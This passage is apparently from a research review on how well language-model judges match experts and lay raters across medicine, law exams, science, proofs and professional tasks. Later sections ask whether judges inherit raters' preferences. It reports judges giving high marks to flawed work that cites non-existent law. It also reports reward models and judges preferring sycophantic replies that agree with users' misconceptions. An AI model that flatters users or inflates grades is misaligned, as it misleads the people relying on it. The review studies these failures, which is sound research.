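In the audit, replacing the experts with the best-matching judge changed 57% of the scores. Another expert would also have changed many of them, since the human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges differ from experts most where the experts are unanimous. This is partly because their measure compares the full spread of verdicts, so any departure from a unanimous panel counts as severe. When they measured the distance from the experts' median score instead, the judges did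 slightly better on unanimous items.

#### Missing content

Model judges are often stricter than clinicians about omissions. In Rwanda, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, but they were not similarly lenient about missing information. In the German documents, the best-matching judge rated nursing summaries about one point lower for thoroughness than the experts did. The surgical judge rejected 50 correct replies, half of them as incomplete or not specific enough.

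This fits the judges' preference for long answers and GPT-4's tendency to mistake detail for clarity in the dietetics and mental health study. Pakull and colleagues cite that study and suggest that their judges' priorities may also be closer to those of lay people, but they have no lay ratings to test this.

A model judge that marks down a summary for lacking background may still overlook a missing warning. Judges seem to do better when the rating form names the omission in advance. The VERA-MH form has an item on whether the chatbot checked if the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. GPT-4o marked this check as missing in 50% of conversations, and clinicians marked it as missing in 53% of their ratings.

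#### Local context

The evidence that judges fail on local context is weak. Williams and colleagues attribute some of the judges' problems to an inability to handle linguistic and cultural context, but the judges that failed on demographic bias did not fail on whether an answer suited conditions in Rwanda. Their test compares average scores, so it doesn't show whether the judges recognised which answers were suitable. The judges' drop in performance in Kinyarwanda is better evidence, though it concerns language more than local knowledge and was small for Claude.

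#### Harm

Model judges can fail to flag serious harm even when their overall agreement is high. On VERA-MH, a majority of clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 cases, and the judges flagged between 77% and 85% of them. An individual clinician would miss some of these cases too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement (alpha 0.82) but flagged the fewest of these cases (77%), while GPT-5.2 flagged the most (85%) with an alpha of 0.78.

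Clinicians objected in 27 of 270 ratings that the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a specific mental health condition, while GPT-4o raised this objection in only 1 of 90. Some of those 27 ratings may come from a clinician whose two colleagues disagreed, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

The results varied far more when Pakull and colleagues asked judges to find errors in letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and the prompt, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the errors that could harm a patient. Yet their chance-corrected agreement with experts was typically about 0.84, presumably because most passages contained no error. The judge that found 90% had the lowest agreement, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms, so a hospital choosing a judge by overall agreement would have rejected it.

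## Checking model judges against lawyers, scientists and other professionals

In law, researchers have tested model judges mostly on exam answers, for which a professor or an examining board has already written a correct solution. In one test, a model judge came closer to expert opinion than individual experts did. In another, a model judge gave 85 marks out of 100 to an answer that the examiners thought was worth 8. Studies in science and other professions cover a wider range of work, from mathematical proofs to business documents. As in medicine, none of these studies compares a model judge with both professionals and lay raters.

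### Two law exams with opposite results

For *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and had language models answer them. The judge combined three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Each compared an answer with the professor's reference answer and scored it, and the lowest of the three scores counted. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level training in law, had refined the judge's instructions on trial answers until the scores satisfied them.

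Three legal experts, all co-authors of the paper, independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, each spending about 12 minutes per answer. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, and two experts typically differed by about two points. The researchers then applied the alternative annotator test without its usual allowance for a model's lower cost. For each expert in turn, they checked whether the ensemble's score or that expert's score was closer to the mean of the other two experts' scores. The ensemble was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

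Fan and colleagues also tried imaginary judges that give every answer the same score. A judge that always gave a middling score of 3 or 4 did at least as well as the expert in about 51% of comparisons, so the expert was not hard to match or beat on this test. The ensemble's 71% is clearly better, but the baseline for comparison is 51% rather than zero.

The experts may have done badly partly because some were stricter than others, as a correlation well above the weighted kappa suggests. But differences in strictness would mainly hurt the strictest and the most lenient expert, and all three lost by similar margins. Ordinary inconsistency in the experts' scores probably contributed too.

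Fan and colleagues chose the ensemble after comparing twelve judges and combinations of judges on the same 50 answers, so its result may be inflated. But Claude Sonnet 4 (78%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (76%) each beat all three experts on their own, so the general result does not depend on that choice. The ensemble's members did less well separately. GPT-4o reached 66%, DeepSeek-V3 reached 57%, and Qwen3-32B reached 53%, barely more than the judge that always gives the same score. Taking the lowest of their scores probably helped because these models tended to score too high.

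The experts' task was also narrower than ordinary legal work. They gave points for how much of the professor's answer a model had reproduced (5 points for about half of the relevant content) and subtracted points for errors. The study therefore shows that a model judge can compare an answer with a correct solution about as well as a lawyer can, but not that it could have recognised a good answer without the solution.

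Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, found something very different. They entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a fictional case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments. GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

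| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and analysed a problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. Its marks for language and style, which were worth only 10 marks, were close to the committee's except for Bielik's text, which GPT-4o gave 8 and the committee gave 3.

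Lowering GPT-4o's marks to match the committee's average would not separate the worst judgment from the others. GPT-4o's average was about 63 marks higher, and subtracting 63 from each of its totals leaves 25, 27 and 22, compared with the committee's 37, 30 and 8.

The sample is tiny, with three answers to one case and one model judge. The paper gives one committee mark per answer, so readers cannot tell how much individual examiners would have differed. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, which could have made its marking harsher. But harsher marking by the committee would not explain why GPT-4o gave 28 of 30 marks for legal provisions to a text that cites non-existent ones.

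Both judges had a correct solution, so that can't by itself explain the difference, even though references greatly improved judges' accuracy in the finance experiments. Both studies also used GPT-4o. In the Swiss study, it was the most generous of four judges whose strictness the researchers compared. The lowest-score rule corrected for this, but the Polish study had no such correction.

The instructions also differed. The Swiss judge had to treat anything not in the professor's answer as a fault unless it was certain that the addition was correct and relevant, and it had to check statutory citations down to the paragraph. The Polish judge had broader criteria, such as whether a text used existing, necessary and applicable laws. A fluent judgment full of plausible citations can seem to meet that criterion. A full judgment also gives a model judge more to check than most exam answers do. Three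 Polish answers are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

### Ranking models and marking answers

A judge can rank models correctly while giving all of them marks that are too high. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested only the ranking, using questions from the Greek bar exam, which asks candidates to apply statutes to the facts of a case. Two licensed lawyers scored five models' answers to each of 87 questions, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for the facts, the cited articles and the legal analysis. The lawyers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74.

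The judges saw the same material as the lawyers, including the model answer. The researchers measured their agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which takes each pair of models and compares how confidently the lawyers' scores and the judge's scores put one ahead of the other:

score for a pair = 1 − |p(lawyers) − p(judge)|

Here p is the probability that the first model would lead by at least this much if the two models were equally good. If p is 0.02 from the lawyers' scores and 0.30 from the judge's, the pair scores 0.72. The final score is the average over all pairs. When the lawyers' scores clearly separate the models, a judge that gives them all similar scores will get about 0.5.

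In a second version of the test, legal experts marked the passages of each model answer that deal with the facts, the articles and the analysis, and highlighted the words an answer must cover. These markings serve as a simple rubric and take much less work than writing out criteria and points for each question.

| Judge | Plain model answer | Marked-up model answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
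| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek model | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The markings made GPT-4.1-mini as good a judge as the larger GPT-4.1, but made Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano worse. A judge apparently has to be fairly capable to use such guidance. The two best figures match the lawyers' figure of 0.85, although the judges had the easier task of matching the two lawyers' combined scores. The lawyers who scored the answers also seem to have marked up the model answers, so the judge may have learned something about their particular standards.

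Soft pairwise accuracy cannot detect a judge that inflates every score by the same amount, because the differences between models don't change. Such inflation would distort Chlapanis and colleagues' comparison of the judge's scores with human candidates' marks, a comparison they call illustrative. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an average of 8.40 and GPT-4.1 an average of 8.32, while official examiners gave human candidates an average of 7.78. When the lawyers scored the models on the 2024 exam, none of the five models reached the human average.

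Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, compared OpenAI's o1 as a judge with official examiners on human-written answers to the Brazilian bar exam. They gave o1 the official model answer and a table of the points each element was worth. Its scores correlated strongly with the examiners'. However, the answers came from candidates who had passed, with at least 6 points out of 10, so the test doesn't show whether o1 can identify a failing answer, which GPT-4o could not do in Poland. Pires and colleagues had first tried GPT-4o as the judge but rejected it because it gave scores outside the permitted range and made mistakes adding up the points.

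### Legal work without a model answer

Much legal work has no official solution. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examines explanations for a program's predictions that a state had violated someone's human rights. The explanations consisted of passages from cases before the European Court of Human Rights. For each of ten cases, two automatic techniques and one lawyer each selected passages. A second lawyer then decided whether each of the 30 selections supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient for that finding.

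Three open-weight models answered the same two questions without a model answer. Without examples of the lawyer's decisions, Llama 3.1's kappa with the lawyer was 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support, Mixtral's was 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma 2's was −0.03 and −0.23. Examples raised Gemma's kappas and lowered Llama's.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that current open-weight models are not reliable enough to judge in law. Their results are compatible with that conclusion but too uncertain to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's best result runs from 0.05 to 0.71, from almost no agreement to what researchers usually call substantial agreement. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so they were not current when the paper appeared. Only one lawyer judged the selections, so the models' agreement with that lawyer can't be compared with agreement between lawyers. Four legal experts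 had needed twelve trial cases and several rounds of discussion to settle what "support" should mean, which suggests that a second lawyer might have disagreed with the first quite often.

The lawyer rejected most of the automatic techniques' selections because they were meaningless fragments, such as a few words around a paragraph number. A reader with no legal training could have rejected many of them too, so a lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main reason for the models' poor results.

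Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, had difficulty with their legal experts. They had models write section headings for briefs to the US Supreme Court. A brief is the document in which a lawyer presents arguments to a court, and its headings summarise those arguments. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the headings on a scale from 1 to 5, using published advice on legal writing and no reference answer. Legal experts who scored some of the headings often disagreed, and some gave reasons so generic or irrelevant that the researchers suspected them of using AI.

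One of the researchers with a legal background therefore scored how fair the ratings were, from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). The researcher did not know which ratings came from the judge, because the team had shuffled them and reworded the explanations. The judge's ratings averaged 4.6 for headings that summarised a section and 4.9 for headings that filled a gap in an argument. The human experts' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2 for the first type and from 3.1 to 4.3 for the second.

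This is weaker evidence than a comparison with independent scores. A reader who sees a score with a reasonable explanation may accept it, even if they would have chosen a different score on their own. The human experts also set a low standard if some of them did not do the work. The study shows that o3-mini gave more convincing ratings than these experts, but not that it judges headings as a careful lawyer would.

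The judge gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3, compared with 3.4 to 3.5 for the original headings by Supreme Court lawyers. The researchers then removed about 43% of the examples for the first task and 22% for the second because the judge had scored the lawyers' headings too low. The lawyers may have written weak headings, or the judge may give higher scores to text written by models, as some judges did with hospital documents. The judge and GPT-4o also come from the same developer. One researcher read 105 of the generated summaries and agreed that those with a score of 4 or 5 were better than the rest, but did not compare them with the lawyers' headings.

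### What lay people think of legal advice from models

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked lay people how willing they would be to act on legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. The three experiments had 288 participants in total. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In the third experiment, participants told the two kinds of advice apart more often than expected by chance, so the preference may partly reflect a style they could recognise.

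The study did not include a model judge, so it cannot show whether one would share this preference. People's willingness to act on advice is also weak evidence that the advice is correct. The Polish examiners described a similar danger. GPT-4.1's judgment looked to them like a genuine legal document at first, and they found its errors only on closer reading. They worried that people without their experience would miss them. GPT-4o's mark of 88 for this judgment is what one would expect from someone who only glanced at it, but nobody asked lay people to mark it.

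### Scientific answers and research ideas

SciArena is a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two model answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges against these votes. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while researchers who voted on the same comparisons agreed with one another about 82% of the time. By contrast, in the Swiss and Greek exam studies, where the judges had a solution to compare the answers with, the best judges did at least about as well as an individual lawyer.

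The judge in SciArena had no reference answer. As in dietetics, the votes are overall preferences, so they don't show whether the judge missed faults or gave them too little weight.

Experts agree so little about the quality of new research ideas that a model judge has hardly any consensus to match. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had specialists in language processing review ideas written by people and by a model. They then split the reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups picked the same best and worst ideas. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, and the best model judge, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 53.3%. Both figures are close to the chance level of 50%, so the small gap between them is a sign that the ideas are hard to judge, not that the model judges them well.

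Reviews of finished papers give a more favourable picture of model judges. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the points that GPT-4 and human reviewers raised. For papers in the *Nature* family of journals, the overlap between GPT-4 and a human reviewer was about 31%, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. This doesn't show that GPT-4 would have accepted or rejected the same papers, because a model can raise the same points as a reviewer but give them different weight.

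Experts can also agree with a judge because they have already seen its verdict. In a study of K–12 science teaching materials, experts saw the model's score before judging it. This raises the same doubt as the study of legal briefs, because seeing a score can pull an expert's opinion towards it. Agreement is likely to be higher than if the experts had scored independently.

### Mathematical proofs

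A proof is either valid or not, and a competent reader can usually check it from the text. Grading proofs therefore tests whether a judge can follow an argument closely, and it depends less on outside facts than grading legal or medical answers does.

Early model judges marked mathematical proofs far too generously. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts mark models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most models received less than 5% of the available marks. When o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the solutions, they gave up to 20 times as many marks as the experts did. A judge that gives substantial marks to worthless proofs is of little use, although the ratio is so large partly because the experts' scores were close to zero.

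Later the same year, several of the same researchers found much better judges. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 85.4% of the test proofs, compared with 90.4% for a human judge. The difference from the earlier study is too large to come from the newer models alone. The problems and proofs were also different, and a judge that only has to say "correct" or "incorrect" cannot inflate partial marks.

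In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs written by models, using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. The models' average marks from Gemini correlated with their average marks from human experts at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Because these correlations compare averages, such a judge may rank models reliably and still approve a particular proof that contains a gap.

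### Professional work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval is a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared those solutions with ones produced by AI models, without knowing which was which.

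In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe the collection and an automated grader they built to make these comparisons. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is only five points, but 71% is not a demanding standard. If verdicts split evenly between two options, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.32 and 0.42.

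An average over many occupations may hide large differences between them. A grader could match experts well on spreadsheets and poorly on care plans and still average 66% agreement. The researchers do not treat the grader as a replacement for expert judgement.

### Where newer judges have improved

In law and mathematics, the judges' worst errors were giving high marks to work that looked professional but had serious faults in substance. The judges did best when they had a correct solution and precise instructions for using it, and when they compared models rather than deciding whether a particular answer was acceptable. Small gaps between judges and experts are harder to interpret for research ideas and general professional work, because the experts often disagreed with each other.

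The clearest evidence of progress comes from the Swiss exam answers, where older and newer judges scored the same texts. GPT-4o, from 2024, came at least as close to expert opinion as an individual expert in 66% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did so in 76% to 78%. They also scored more strictly, so some of the gain may come from correcting GPT-4o's generous scores rather than from better legal knowledge.

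There is less sign of change on general questions. In a 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as GPT-4 had in 2023, although the two papers may have counted agreement differently. People often disagree with one another on these comparisons, so even a better judge could agree with them only slightly more often.

None of the judges in the legal, scientific and professional studies dates from 2026. Current models are probably better than GPT-4o at noticing that a statute does not exist, especially if they can look it up, but these studies have not tested that. The medical results are a reason for caution, since five judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all failed to report the demographic bias that doctors in Rwanda found.

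## Whether model judges inherit lay raters' preferences

Szymanski and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts in dietetics and mental health because its developers had tuned it on lay people's preferences. Lay raters overlook the kind of fault that experts object to, and some biases in preference data reappear in models trained on it. But three other explanations would account for the same agreement rates, and none of the studies here includes the training comparison needed to tell them apart.

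### Four explanations and what they predict

*Inheritance* means that the judge learned in preference training to favor what lay raters favor and overlook what they overlook, even where it has the knowledge to judge better.

*Missing knowledge* means that the judge, like the lay raters, doesn't know that the advice is bad. For example, GPT-4o graded answers poorly when it had got the question wrong itself.

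*Shared cues* means that the judge and the lay raters both treat length, fluency or a confident tone as signs of quality, because these are easy to notice.

*The question* means that the judge did what the prompt asked, which in GPT-4's case was to predict what people in general would prefer.

| Explanation | Judge without preference training | Judge with more knowledge | Judge given criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
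| Inheritance | Has no special leaning towards lay raters | Still sides with lay raters | Moves towards experts if the criteria make it use what it knows |
| Missing knowledge | Sides with lay raters just as much | Moves towards experts | Changes little, unless the criteria supply the missing facts |
| Shared cues | Sides with lay raters if it already relies on the same cues | Moves towards experts only if it checks the content instead | Moves towards experts if the criteria direct it to the content |
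| The question | Sides with lay raters as far as it can follow the prompt | Predicts lay preferences even better | Moves towards experts once the prompt asks for their standard |

Shared cues also predict that the leaning towards lay raters will disappear when the answers have the same length and style.

A model judge may agree with lay raters because it inherited their preferences or because it relies on the same cue they do, such as length. Both explanations are true if the judge learned to rely on length from raters who rewarded it. They differ only if the judge relied on length before its preference training.

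### A model of visible and hidden quality

A small model shows why agreement rates can't settle the matter. It comes from none of the studies and is only an illustration.

Suppose two answers differ in visible quality *v*, such as clarity, and in hidden quality *h*, such as medical safety. The two differences are independent, follow bell curves and have equal spread. Lay raters choose by *v* alone. Experts choose by *v + h*. The judge chooses by *v + c·h*, where *c* is the weight it gives to hidden quality. If *r* is the correlation between the scores of two raters, they choose the same answer at this rate:

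agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The judge's correlation with lay raters is 1/√(1 + *c*²), and its correlation with experts is (1 + *c*)/√(2(1 + *c*²)).

| Weight *c* on hidden quality | Agreement with lay raters | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.41 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |

The two rates cross at *c* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A judge can therefore give hidden quality 40% of the weight that experts give it and still agree slightly more with lay people.

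Random error in the judge lowers both correlations by the same factor, so the crossing point does not move. If a judge with *c* = 0 made enough random errors to lower its agreement with lay raters to 80%, it would agree with experts about 69% of the time. GPT-4 under the default instruction also agreed with lay raters on 80% of the dietetics and mental health prompts, and its agreement with experts was below this 69% by only one or two prompts in 25. The results therefore fit a judge that gives hidden quality no weight, but with so few prompts they also fit one that gives it some weight.

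None of this shows why *c* is low. To find out, researchers have to change something about the judge, such as its knowledge, instructions or training.

### What human ratings overlook

Model judges can inherit the blind spot from lay raters only if lay ratings have it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group marked ten types of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

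Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. A developer who trains a model on overall ratings therefore gives it only a weak signal about truth. The errors may have lowered ratings less partly because the raters didn't notice them.

A second experiment supports this. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with rated quality, although better answers may sound more assertive. The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their labels, and they knew what the experiment was about, so the labels are only an estimate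 of the true error rate.

These findings suggest that inheritance is possible, because lay ratings underweight the kind of fault defined as hidden in the model above. They also support the part of the shared-cues explanation that concerns human raters. The study didn't include a model judge, so it can't show whether a judge picks up either habit.

### What human ratings reward

Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a set of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred an answer.

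Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed the probability that they preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

*From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* qualifies the result by re-examining hh-rlhf and two other human preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore push models to agree in some cases without teaching them flattery throughout.

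In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared lay people with the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, on the same kind of material. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model's training data included human judgments of helpfulness.

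The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Missing knowledge in the model explains this as well as a blind spot inherited from raters does. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The hardest misconceptions were therefore those that Claude 2, a closely related model, tended to rate as true, and a reward model with similar errors would score them highly regardless of who had rated its training data.

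Changing the instructions helps to separate the explanations. When Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often. It must have detected some falsehoods that it had previously accepted, which counts against missing knowledge as the whole explanation and favours inheritance or the question.

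Without the request for truth, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time when choosing the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful answer. Adding the request closed only a small part of that gap, so the reward model may not have recognised the falsehoods it still picked.

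### From preference data to reward models and judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to trace biases from data to models. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the majority verdict was used. The raters were crowd workers for four of the five features.

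The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and three commercial models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For list formatting, the link between the data and the models' preferences is fairly clear. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. As inheritance predicts, the reward models also strongly preferred lists in the test pairs. So did the people, and the models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time.

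The other features fit less well. When just one answer in a pair from the training sample contained jargon, it was the preferred answer only 54.4% of the time. But the reward models favoured jargon and vagueness so much more than people did that they contradicted the majority verdict on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. A judge that had simply copied lay raters would also have a negative correlation.

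Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. If so, a judge trained on lay preferences would inherit them in exaggerated form and become more superficial than the lay raters. It would then agree poorly with both experts and lay people, which did not happen in dietetics. The Skywork collection also merges several datasets, including one designed to counteract such biases, so its labels don't reflect lay preferences alone.

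The three commercial judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Their developers haven't published their preference data, so outsiders can't trace this bias to its source. The reward models, whose data is public, chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the preferred answer beat one with an exaggerated bias, and trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not originally favoured more than people did. The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

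Preference data can fairly easily change which responses a reward model scores highly. This is the best evidence that model judges could inherit raters' preferences in the way supporters of that explanation propose. It doesn't show that the original biases came from the preference data, because further training can also correct a bias that a model acquired earlier.

### Before and after preference training

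A chatbot usually learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns from examples of good answers in supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes after both, so a bias that is present before it must have another source.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training probably contributed.

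The effect of fine-tuning on sycophancy depends on the test. When users disputed correct answers to maths and medical questions, the three pretrained models gave in more often than their fine-tuned versions, and in one model fine-tuning cut the rate from 78% to 61%. When users asked for personal advice, fine-tuning greatly increased sycophancy, from 41% to 77% in another model.

These results weaken the case that preference ratings are the main source, but they concern the answers models give, not the answers models favour as judges. The results also don't rule out human taste as a source. The people who write or select fine-tuning examples decide what a good answer looks like, and a model can learn from their choices without being trained on comparisons between answers.

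Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to many variations of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models had the same leanings.

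The researchers then trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preferences with the same settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

Judges trained on the same raters' preferences can therefore have different values, which inheritance alone can't explain. The evidence is narrow, because a choice between "love" and "freedom" has no correct answer and reveals little about whether a judge can detect a harmful diet. The controlled experiments also used small models of two or three billion parameters. But larger Llama and Gemma models showed similar differences, which tended to grow with model size.

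*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing judges before and after tuning. It measures self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, by comparing the judge's choices with the combined verdict of three strong models. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers by 25.6 percentage points after pretraining alone, but by only 0.2 points after further training.

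Later training may have reduced the bias, but the pretrained model may also have been too poor a judge for its bias to be measured. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, so it appears biased whenever they deserve to win less often than that. The smallest Qwen model in the study had a self-preference of 41.7 points against a far larger Llama model. Random choice would produce that figure if the Qwen model's answers deserved to win about 8% of the time.

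Chen and colleagues did not compare the judges with experts or lay raters, so their results favour none of the four explanations for why judges agree with lay raters rather than experts. The results do show that untuned judges are difficult to test, because poor instruction-following lowers their agreement with everyone. A lower rate of agreement with lay raters after pretraining alone would therefore not be evidence that judges inherit lay raters' preferences. A fair test would compare the untuned judge's agreement with lay raters to its agreement with experts.

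### Length and stated criteria

Model judges do not all share lay raters' preference for long answers, which suggests that they do not all rely on the same visible cues. In *Judging the Judges (2026)*, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers that had been lengthened, Claude leaned towards the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data (2026)* found a preference for length in three judges but not in a fourth, a Skywork model, and suggests that differences in training may be responsible. Shared cues may explain why a particular judge sides with lay raters, but this needs to be checked for each judge.

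*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges (2026)* tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. This is some evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain judges' biases in general, although a strong judge may still lack the specialist knowledge that a particular answer requires.

The empathy study supports the explanation that a judge's ratings depend on the question it is asked. Gemini answered defined questions in that study, and its ratings were much closer to the experts' than to the crowd's. Gemini's developers tune it on preferences, so such tuning does not make a judge rate like a lay person in every task.

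However, listing criteria in the prompt does not always make a judge use them. *Style Outweighs Substance (2024)* examined GPT-4 judges that had to consider several criteria before giving an overall preference. The judges weighted the criteria very unequally and nearly ignored some. Mentioning safety alongside other qualities may therefore not change the verdict. This finding fits inheritance or shared cues better than an explanation based on the question asked, because the prompt told the judges to consider the criteria they nearly ignored.

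### Creative writing without obvious errors

Another way to test for shared cues is to remove as many of them as possible. *Beyond Correctness (2026)* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts, two thirds in English and one third in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The set excludes texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length.

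Eleven evaluators with eight hours of training scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The set included a pair of texts if at least two of three evaluators favoured the same one and the scores differed by at least one point. Seven reward models and 14 model judges then had to identify the preferred text.

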